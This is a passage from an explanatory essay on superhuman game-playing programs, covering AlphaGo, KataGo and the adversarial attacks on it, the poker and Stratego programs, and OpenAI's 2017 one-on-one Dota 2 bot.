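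In March 2016, AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won 18 international titles and expected to win easily. AlphaGo had improved a great deal in the previous five months, and it won 4–1.

The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game, a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Professionals avoided such moves so early in the game because they let the opponent take solid territory along the side. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. AlphaGo chose it anyway after searching ahead, which shows how search could take the program beyond the human games it had learned from. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* treats the move as a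 leading example of knowledge that a machine had and people did not.

Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move, wedging a stone between two of AlphaGo's at move 78. AlphaGo replied badly, but its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate fell sharply only around move 87, when AlphaGo could no longer recover. AlphaGo had been much stronger than Lee for most of the match, but it badly misjudged this kind of position.

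Winning four games out of five was, on its own, modest evidence that AlphaGo was the better player, because a player facing an equal opponent would do at least that well 19% of the time. The evidence became stronger around the start of 2017, when an improved version called Master won 60 fast online games against leading professionals without a loss. In May 2017 Master beat Ke Jie of China, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in slower games. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

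### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It started with random play and used a single network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning.

AlphaGo Zero's training relied on a network playing better with search than without it. The program chose each move in its self-play games with a tree search. DeepMind then trained the network to suggest the moves that the search had favoured and to predict the winner. Each improved network made the next round of searches better. AlphaGo Zero no longer needed random playouts.

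After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. DeepMind added some randomness to the choice of moves in self-play, as Tesauro had suggested for games without dice. AlphaZero later used the same method in chess.

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900, according to Beheim. The comparison is only rough because AlphaGo Zero's rating comes from games against other programs. Taken literally, the gap means that the best human would win about one game in 1,600.

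### How professionals changed their play

Free programs of this type became available in 2017, and professionals began to train with them. One of the strongest is KataGo, which the American programmer David Wu published in 2019. Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo to grade 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, 2023). They compared the estimated chance of winning after each move with the estimate after the program's best move. The quality of professional moves hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

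Memorising the program's moves can't explain all of the players' improvement. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any recorded sequence. Players also replied better when an opponent had just deviated from the program's recommended moves.

Professionals also left known sequences earlier in the game. Before the change, the first new move in a game was 0.61 points worse than other moves on the team's quality index, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap shrank to 0.09 points.

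There is some evidence that a program's grades track players' strength and don't merely reward people for playing like a program. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) tested a similar measure on almost a million moves and found that the average gap from the program's standard was 3.43 for winners and 3.88 for losers, a small difference.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found the largest gains early in the game. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained more than older ones. The review also describes the best evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly,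 while their peers outside did.

The effect on style is less clear. Beheim examined the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600 and found a burst of change that peaked in 2018 and soon faded, with no new families of openings. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, conclude that AI advanced knowledge but reduced diversity. This could be consistent with the rise in new moves, since each game may depart from previously recorded games sooner while players as a group draw on fewer ideas.

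Cerioli and colleagues measured how strongly the fates of different groups and areas on the board depend on one another. Professionals now leave more of these connections unresolved, as programs do. But the trend began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee, so AlphaGo can't fully explain it.

### The attack on KataGo

None of these results could show whether KataGo was vulnerable to a strategy that had never come up in self-play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such a strategy in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training a program solely to beat KataGo.

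The attacking program began with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side of the games. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. The untrained program would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength, so training started against an early, weak version and moved on to stronger ones, which were then allowed more and more search.

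The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. The team then barred KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

Training against the fixed version produced a more serious attack. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties, capturing enough stones at once to decide the game. KataGo could often save the ring if it reacted in time, but it usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before.

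The attacker won 97% of games against the ordinary version of KataGo when KataGo's search made 4,096 walks through the tree per move. The team estimates that this much search is already enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. At ten million walks, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

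The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every human who plays normally, but the attacker is not good at Go. Amateurs beat it easily because they notice that the ring is in danger.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned it from the game records. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack to beat several other leading programs.

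### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring of stones under attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it was trained further and then won 47% of games against the new KataGo, which used 4,096 search visits per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. Wu had suggested that the convolutional network learned a local rule for judging whether a group was alive, and that this rule failed on large rings.

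| Defence | New attack | Walks per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
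| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. All the other attacks in the table use rings, and the differences among them hardly matter to a person.

The defences had some effect. KataGo learned to beat any fixed attacker, and the separately trained attacker in the table won only about 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 times per move. But the team could always train a new attacker that worked at some level of search, usually with a fraction of the defender's compute. The transformer result makes Wu's explanation unlikely, at least as a complete one. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, but they have not tested this by training an equally strong program in another way.

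### Shin Jin-seo's two stones

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* included the handicap, the most important condition, in its headline. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* and Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) left it out of theirs.

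With this handicap, Black has two stones on the board before White's first move. The organisers estimated that this put Shin about 18 points ahead, nearly three times an ordinary komi, and the broadcast's program gave him a 99% chance of winning at the start. Shin had chosen the number of stones himself. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and that three stones would have made him the favourite. He had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice, even with two stones, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

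The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. This probably didn't bring KataGo close to human strength, since it could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds.

| Game | Result | Points KataGo gained on Shin's 18.5-point start |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned after 245 moves, about 28.8 points behind | 47 |
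| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 7 |

KataGo outscored Shin after the opening stones in every game. If he had played the same way from an even start, he would have lost all three. The last column probably overstates the gap in skill, because a player who is ahead gives up points to avoid risk. In the second game, for instance, Shin used a memorised sequence of more than 50 moves to settle a quarter of the board before KataGo could complicate it.

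Three games are too few to establish the right handicap, and Shin told The Korea Times that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. But the result counts against the view of some analysts that a top professional might need six stones. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, thought even three would have been difficult without ten years of learning from AI.

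Shin needed a two-stone head start against KataGo, while Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten it after giving it nine stones. These results are compatible because Shin tried to play better Go than KataGo, or at least not much worse, while Pelrine led it into a kind of position that it couldn't judge. A program can be far better than any person in almost every position and still lose to someone who knows how to reach one of the exceptions.

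An online essay concluded from the attack that there were probably no superhuman Go programs, since strong human players could beat the best ones. That is a fair objection to calling the 2022 version of KataGo superhuman against every opponent, but it is less convincing as a claim about skill at Go, because the same trick fails against an amateur who counts liberties. It is unclear whether the attack would have worked on the version Shin faced, which had probably trained on many ring positions. If so, he might have been able to win an even game without being the better player.

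## Poker and Stratego: games with hidden information

In poker and Stratego, as in Dota 2, the value of a move depends partly on what the opponent believes about the hidden information. These games therefore needed different methods from chess and Go, where a single score for each position is enough. Programs beat leading specialists at two-player no-limit poker in 2017, but none did so at Stratego until 2025.

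### Why good players bluff at random

Suppose Ann and Bob each put one chip into a pot. Ann draws a card that only she can see, and it has an even chance of beating Bob's. She can check or bet two more chips. If she checks, they show their cards and the winner takes the pot. If she bets, Bob must either fold and give up the pot or call by adding two chips of his own.

Ann should always bet with a winning card. The table shows her average profit in chips per hand, depending on what she does with a losing card.

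| With a losing card, Ann | Bob always folds | Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|
| never bluffs | 0 | +1 |
| always bluffs | +1 | 0 |
| bluffs half the time | +½ | +½ |

Even with the same card and the same pot, Ann's best move depends on what Bob believes about her. If he believes that she never bluffs, he folds whenever she bets, so she does best by bluffing. If he believes that she always bluffs, he calls, and bluffing becomes her worst move. If Ann bluffs half the time, she makes half a chip per hand whatever Bob does. She has to choose at random, because Bob could learn any regular pattern. Bob can also prevent her from making more than half a chip per hand by calling half the time at random.

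### Equilibrium and regret

When Ann bluffs half the time and Bob calls half the time, neither can do better by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy.

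The exploitability of a strategy is how much worse it does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces its most damaging opponent. If Ann never bluffs, Bob can hold her to 0 instead of ½, so her exploitability is half a chip per hand.

Like perfect play in a solved game, an equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. This does no better than break even on average against someone who always plays rock.

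Programs can approach an equilibrium through self-play, commonly by using regret matching. The regret for a move is a running total of how much more the player would have scored by making that move each time. On the next turn, the player chooses among the moves with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. In the example below, a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the player starts with equal probabilities.

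| Round | Chance of rock, paper, scissors | Player's move | Opponent's move | Score | Change in regrets | Total regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Rock | Paper | −1 | 0, +1, +2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, ⅓, ⅔ | Scissors | Rock | −1 | +1, +2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | ⅙, ½, ⅓ | Paper | Rock | +1 | −1, 0, −2 | 0, 3, 0 |

In the first round, paper would have drawn, one point better than losing, and scissors would have won, two points better. After the third round, only paper has positive regret, so the player is certain to play paper in the fourth, and scissors would beat it. The strategy in any single round can therefore be poor, but if both players learn this way, the average of their strategies over many rounds approaches the equilibrium.

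Counterfactual regret minimisation extends this idea to every decision in a hand of poker. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe how their program plays a hand against itself and then works out what one side would have earned by choosing differently. It can do this because it controls both sides and so knows how the opponent would have replied.

### From limit poker to six players

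In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in three stages. The players bet before the first stage and after each one. A player may fold, call or raise, and wins by making everyone else fold or by having the best five-card hand at the end. "Heads-up" means two players. In limit hold'em, bet sizes are fixed, while in no-limit a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips.

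Machines mastered heads-up limit hold'em first. According to Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, the program Polaris beat a team of professionals in 2008, and Cepheus "essentially solved" the game in 2015. The game has just under 10^14 decision points, few enough for a version of counterfactual regret minimisation to cover all of them. It is only "essentially" solved because the solution approximates an equilibrium very closely but is still slightly exploitable.

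No-limit has about 10^160 decision points. Programmers first dealt with this by solving a smaller imitation of the game, which they called an abstraction. It might treat a bet of $101 as a bet of $100, and group similar hands together. The results were poor. In 2015 a program called Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 9 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Professionals consider a margin of 5 per 100 sizable.)

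These programs also had far worse flaws than Claudico's loss suggested. Moravčík and colleagues tested three of them with a method that looks for profitable replies, and it could win more than 300 big blinds per 100 hands, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 75.

DeepStack, which Moravčík and colleagues built in Alberta and Prague, works out a new strategy each time it has to act instead of storing a complete one in advance. It looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network as its evaluation function. AlphaGo's value network scores a position from the board alone, but DeepStack's needs both what is on the table and the probability of each hand that either player might hold. It returns a separate value for each of those hands. The team trained the network on 11 million randomly generated situations, without any hands played by people.

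A new strategy for the rest of a hand must also fit the way the program has played so far. If it has been betting only with strong cards, for example, a later bluff will look different to the opponent than if it had been betting with any cards. DeepStack therefore keeps two lists. One gives the probability that it would have reached this point with each hand it could hold, and the other the amount the opponent could expect to win with each hand they could hold.

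Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, combines the two approaches. It plays the early betting from a precomputed "blueprint" strategy and solves the later part of each hand as it arises. The new solution must leave the opponent roughly no better off than the blueprint did, whatever cards the opponent holds. In one small version of poker, solving the ending without this condition raised exploitability from 4 to 40 big blinds per 100 hands, while solving with it reduced exploitability to 1.

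Neither program could simply take on more opponents, because an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee against losing when there are more than two players. Facebook's announcement of the six-player program Pluribus (2019) illustrates this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be far from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many of them, and players who each aim for a different one may end up side by side.

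Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up on a guarantee and aimed only to beat strong players in practice. Pluribus starts from a self-play blueprint and searches a few moves ahead. Beyond that point, it assumes each player may follow the blueprint or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often, so a plan that works only if the others never change their play scores badly. Training took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost less than $150 at cloud prices.

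### The matches against professionals

| | DeepStack | Libratus | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played or announced | November–December 2016 | January 2017 | July 2019 |
| Players at the table | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 | 10,000 |
| Opponents | 33 professionals from 17 countries | 4 heads-up specialists | 13 professionals, 5 at a time |
| Margin per 100 hands | 49 big blinds | 14.7 big blinds | About 5 big blinds |
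| Significance | More than 20 standard errors | p = 0.0002 | p = 0.021 |
| Method of reducing luck | AIVAT | Duplicate hands | AIVAT |

Luck can hide a difference in skill in poker, as it can in backgammon, even over tens of thousands of hands. To reduce this effect, the organisers of the Libratus match used duplicate hands. Carnegie Mellon University explained before the match that the four professionals would play in pairs, with one member of each pair receiving the cards that the computer held against the other. Any run of good cards the computer had against one player would therefore also go to that player's partner.

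AIVAT is a statistical correction that, when the program receives strong cards, subtracts what such cards are worth on average. If a hand is worth five big blinds and the program wins eight with it, AIVAT credits it with three. The corrections average zero over all possible deals, so they favour neither side. In the DeepStack study, they cut the standard deviation by 85%, equivalent to playing about 44 times as many hands.

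DeepStack's margin was so large that it raises doubts about its opponents. The professionals lost about two-thirds as much as they would have by folding every hand. Only 11 of the 33 completed the 3,000 hands the organisers asked for, and only the best three of those won prizes, so a player who fell behind had little reason to keep trying. DeepStack did beat ten of the 11 by a statistically significant margin. But Brown and Sandholm point out that its opponents did not specialise in heads-up no-limit, which makes the result weaker evidence that DeepStack could beat the best players.

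Libratus had a harder test against four specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. They played for 20 days at a casino in Pittsburgh, studied the program together between sessions, and shared $200,000, of which $120,000 depended on their results. Libratus beat each of them and finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead. The p-value treats the hands as independent, which they were not, since both sides adapted during the match, but the margin is so large that this is unlikely to change the conclusion.

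Libratus changed during the match, which limits what the match can show about exploits. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, an algorithm looked each night for the gaps the professionals had found and fixed the three most important. A player who discovered a profitable bet size might therefore have had only a day or so to use it, and a version of Libratus that stayed the same throughout might have done worse.

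The two teams disagreed about how to compare their programs. Brown and Sandholm objected that DeepStack had never beaten an earlier leading program, whereas Libratus had beaten the best of them by 6 big blinds per 100 hands. Moravčík and colleagues thought such matches were a poor measure of how easily a program could be exploited. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock beats always playing scissors, but both strategies are equally easy to exploit. The test that had found huge flaws in older programs found none in DeepStack, but it covers only fairly simple counterstrategies, so a more sophisticated one might still exploit the program.

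The evidence for Pluribus is thinner. Its margin was only about two standard errors above zero, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 10 big blinds per 100 hands. In a second test, three professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program:

| Player | Loss per 100 hands, in big blinds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Darren Elias | 4.0 | 2.2 |
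| Chris Ferguson | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Linus Loeliger | 0.5 | 1.0 |

None of the three players' losses reaches two standard errors on its own, but their average loss does. Loeliger nearly broke even, and Facebook notes that many people considered him the best player in the world at this form of poker. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm call Pluribus stronger than top human professionals. It probably was stronger than the group it faced, but these results can't show that it was reliably better than Loeliger.

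### Stratego and the scale of hidden information

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board. The pieces have different ranks, and the opponent sees where they stand but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the lower-ranked piece usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag.

DeepStack could keep a probability for every hand its opponent might hold because there are only 1,326 of them. There are more than 10^33 ways to arrange the pieces in Stratego, so no program can list them. For this reason, DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) mostly avoided search and relied on self-play.

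DeepNash reached expert level, winning 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon and placing in the top three there. But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that this was a weak test. Most strong players had already left Gravon, and the remaining opponents did not know they were playing a program, so had no reason to look for exploits. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

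Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, Ataraxos, so they had an interest in finding fault with DeepNash. But the nine losses are good evidence that DeepNash was not superhuman.

### How Ataraxos works

Ataraxos learned from 163 million games of self-play. One neural network arranged the pieces and another moved them. In games with hidden information, ordinary self-play can keep returning to the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a network that plays rock learns to beat itself with paper, then with scissors, then with rock again.

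Sokota and colleagues damped these cycles by pulling the networks towards random play. They used a strong pull and large updates early in training, then reduced both as training went on. When they weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable and often easy to exploit, and it stopped learning.

They then trained a third network to predict the identities of hidden pieces from what one player could see. The training positions came from the finished networks' games, in which the true identities were available. Some predictions are easy, since a piece that has moved can't be a Bomb or the Flag. Most depend on subtler evidence, such as which enemy pieces the hidden piece has approached.

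Ataraxos chooses a move in four steps:

1. **Guess.** The third network generates possible identities for all the hidden pieces, with likelier arrangements appearing more often.
2. **Play out.** The program tries each candidate move in these imagined positions, and the move network continues for both sides. In the match described below, it looked 40 turns ahead and used 1,000 such continuations per move.
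3. **Score.** It averages the network's estimates of who is winning at the end of the continuations.
4. **Adjust.** It raises the probability of the moves that scored well, then picks one at random using the new probabilities.

This search added about 120 Elo points, giving the program an expected score of 0.67 against the version without it. When the team replaced the guessing network with a cruder one that assumed random play, the gain shrank by about 70 points, though the uncertainty in these ratings is large.

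The adjustment in the last step has to be small. Without a limit on the adjustment, the program fell 360 points below the version with no search. The continuations assume that the opponent plays exactly as the move network would, so an unrestrained search finds moves that work only against that network.

### The match against Pim Niemeijer

In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, who had won four world championships and been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one. *Nature* published the work in its issue of 1 October 2026, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*.

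If the two players had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 matches. The games weren't independent, because Niemeijer could adjust his play, but this should have helped him. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses to exploit repeatedly. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program.

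Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, so he had much less at stake than the professionals who played Libratus. A match against one person also doesn't show how the program would do against other styles of play. But soon afterwards, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against people attending the world championship. The match and the demonstration games together justify calling it superhuman.

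Players noticed that Ataraxos kept its pieces hard to identify, often put strong ones near the front, and made some bluffs that people consider too risky. It also put its Flag in a back corner more often than human players do, although they consider the corner hard to defend.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 Google AI chips for 2 to 3 months | 16 Nvidia graphics processors for a week, then 4 for four days |
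| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

DeepNash's cost is a rough estimate because it relies on one developer's memory of how long training took. Both figures cover only the final training run and exclude salaries and earlier experiments, but a gap of several hundred times is too large for such errors to explain. Ataraxos cost less partly because it had a faster simulator, and it also needed only about a thirtieth as many games. Sokota and colleagues proposed a match between the programs, and DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

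### Other games with hidden information

Sokota and colleagues applied the same methods to Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Their program won all four of its 50-game series against three of the top four players. In the closest series, a version without search beat Niemeijer 26–21 with three draws. The full program then beat Niemeijer 31–14 with five draws. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, they compared their program only with earlier programs, so it is unclear how well it would do against the best human players.

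In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) claim a similar success at Generals.io, a real-time online strategy game. Their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first score leaves little doubt that the program was the stronger player. The second is weaker evidence, since an equal player would do that well about 3% of the time, but the program also finished first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public server.

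Bridge and Diplomacy may still lack a clear superhuman result. In its article on Ataraxos, the French technology site Clubic listed both as games machines had yet to master, though a journalist's summary could easily have missed a recent result. In bridge, two pairs of partners first bid to set the terms of the hand, and partners use their bids to tell each other about their cards. A program beat world champions in 2022, but in a simplified version without the bidding.

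In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private before writing their moves in secret, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Cicero, a program from Meta, reached the top 10% of players in an online league. Clubic reports that Meta presented it as playing at a human level, a weaker claim than superiority over the best players. Diplomacy also poses the problem that Pluribus faced in poker with more than two players. Poker players have little opportunity to form alliances, but a Diplomacy player who can't persuade others to cooperate has little chance of winning.

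## Dota 2 one-on-one: the OpenAI bot of August 2017

Dota 2 players, like poker and Stratego players, can't see everything the opponent is doing, and they must also act in real time. In August 2017 an OpenAI bot played five professionals and one former professional at a reduced, one-on-one version of the game. Counting only games played by the newest version on each day, the bot won 26 and lost one. That is a far better record than Deep Blue or AlphaGo had in the matches that made them famous, but within days visitors to the tournament where the bot played had found ways to beat it.

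### The full game and the one-on-one version

In the full game, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). A team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Each player controls one hero, chosen from more than a hundred, and sees only the parts of the map near the team's own units and buildings.

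Three lanes connect the bases, and towers defend each lane. Creeps, weak soldiers that no player controls, march down the lanes and attack any enemy they meet. A new group sets out every 30 seconds, according to Smerity in *What to pay attention to in the OpenAI Five Benchmark*.

A player earns gold by striking the blow that kills an enemy creep, called a last hit. Players can also kill their own weakened creeps, a move called a deny, so the opponent gets no gold for them. Players spend gold on items, and the items a player chooses make up an item build. Heroes also gain experience, which raises their level and makes them stronger.

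The one-on-one version uses only the middle lane. A player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying the opponent's first tower. If neither happens within ten minutes, the player with more kills wins, and the combined total of last hits and denies breaks a tie, according to Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion*. The rules also ban a few items, including the Bottle and the Soul Ring, which Kotaku describes as helping players recover health and magical energy.

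Dot Esports reported that both players used the same hero, Shadow Fiend, in the bot's games against Arteezy, Sumail and Dendi, its three best-known opponents. Shadow Fiend's main attack, the raze, damages a small area at a set distance in front of him, so he has to stand in the right place and face the right way to hit an enemy.

A game starts with the creep block, in which each player walks in front of their own creeps to slow them down. Each player wants the two groups to meet nearer their own tower, where it is safer to collect last hits.

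A one-on-one match is mostly about timing, positioning and knowing when to fight. The players don't have to choose among heroes, coordinate with teammates or decide which part of the map to defend.

### From scripted rules to a semi-professional's level

OpenAI chose Dota 2 in late 2016, partly for practical reasons. The game ran on Linux and had an interface that let programs read the state of play and issue commands. League of Legends was more popular but had neither advantage, as Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, recalled in *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), a Y Combinator podcast interview with him and his colleague Szymon Sidor.

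The team of about ten started with a bot that followed hand-written rules. Rafał Józefowicz, who had played only three or four games of Dota but watched more than 1,000 hours, spent three months working on the bot. It could get 70 last hits in ten minutes on an empty lane, but reasonably good human players still beat it. A bot trained by reinforcement learning overtook it after a week or two of engineering. By August the learned bot was on course for about 97 last hits in ten minutes, out of a theoretical maximum of 101.

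The first reinforcement learning experiments used a much smaller task called kiting, in which a hero attacks from a distance while staying out of the enemy's reach. The bot beat scripted opponents but did badly against people, who moved in ways that hadn't come up in training. The team therefore varied the training games at random. *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (Peng, 2018) describes heroes that sometimes moved faster or slower than normal, or briefly couldn't walk at all. With these changes the bot began to beat people at kiting, and the team used the same technique in one-on-one games.

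OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days after the match with Dendi, gives the timeline below. MMR is Dota 2's skill rating for players. At the time, 15% of players had an MMR below 1,500, 58% were below 3,000 and 99.99% were below 7,500.

| Date in 2017 | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Scripted hero in the kiting task | First success with reinforcement learning |
| 8 May | Tester with 1,500 MMR | The tester said he was improving faster than the bot |
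| Early June | The same tester | The bot beat him |
| 30 June | Tester with 3,000 MMR | The bot won most games |
| 8 July | Semi-professional tester with 7,500 MMR | The bot barely won its first game |

MMR is only a rough guide to one-on-one skill because players earn it in the full game. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, gave a better indication in a July 2017 email, which OpenAI (2024) published during a legal dispute with its co-founder Elon Musk. He described the best tester as one of the top 30 one-on-one players in North America. The tester won about 30% of his games against the top one-on-one player, which corresponds to a deficit of roughly 150 Elo points.

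After its first win, the bot lost several more games to this tester. Two weeks before the tournament it still beat him only occasionally, and Brockman thought it had about an even chance of success against professionals.

### Five days in Seattle

The matches took place at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. Valve, the game's developer, brought professionals to a converted locker room to play the bot. Only the match with Dendi was on the main stage.

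| Date | Opponent | MMR | Bot's wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 August | Blitz, a former professional | 6,200 | 3 | 0 |
| Monday 7 August | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2 | 1 |
| Monday 7 August | CC&C | 8,900 | 3 | 0 |
| Wednesday 9 August | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Thursday 10 August | Sumail | 8,300 | 6 | 0 |
| Thursday 10 August | Sumail, against Wednesday's version | 8,300 | 1 | 2 |
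| Friday 11 August | Dendi | 7,300 | 2 | 0 |

Pajkatt won his game by buying a magic wand unusually early. A wand gains charges when a visible enemy casts spells nearby, and its owner can spend them to regain health. The bot was normally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but no opponent in training had ever bought an early wand. Suppose Pajkatt had 250 health left and the bot could deal 300 damage before dying. Attacking would be correct unless Pajkatt could use a wand to restore 150 health at the last moment. He lured the bot into a fight and used the wand to survive it.

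That night the team added the wand build to the training games. Training a new bot from scratch would have taken about two weeks, so they modified the training run already in progress. Everyone was too tired to be trusted alone, so two people checked each change. The modified run started at 11 on Tuesday morning.

At one o'clock on Wednesday, three hours before Arteezy was due, the semi-professional tester tried the new version and said it was broken because it took a lot of unnecessary damage at the start. He attacked to show how easily he could kill it, but lost five times before he worked out how to exploit it. In self-play, the bot had learned to look weak, which drew copies of itself into attacking too early.

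Brockman thought this was a bad strategy against a very good player, even though it worked against the copies. The team combined two versions, using Monday's for the first wave of creeps and the new one after that, and finished 20 minutes before Arteezy was due. Sidor stood beside the player, ready to distract him if anything odd happened when the bot switched versions. According to Brockman, the combined bot won three games. By then, the new version had learned to counter the trick through three more hours of self-play, and it won the rest on its own.

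Monday's opponents and Arteezy had all thought Sumail would find a way to win. OpenAI called him the top one-on-one player in the world. He lost 6–0 and called the bot unbeatable. (Brockman later recalled 5–0, but the written timeline is from the same week.)

Dendi, a former world champion and crowd favourite, played the bot on Friday. Mineski's *TI7* (2017) describes the bot's perfect creep block and nearly perfect last hits and denies. The bot was a full level ahead when Dendi made a mistake and died. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI bot crushes top players at Dota 2 tournament*, Dendi lost the first game in about ten minutes, resigned the second and declined a third.

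When the bot beat Dendi, its last training run had been going for about two weeks. The run used features, rewards and item lists that the team had been developing for months. Mineski also told its readers, incorrectly, that the bot had practiced for a week.

### Was the bot undefeated?

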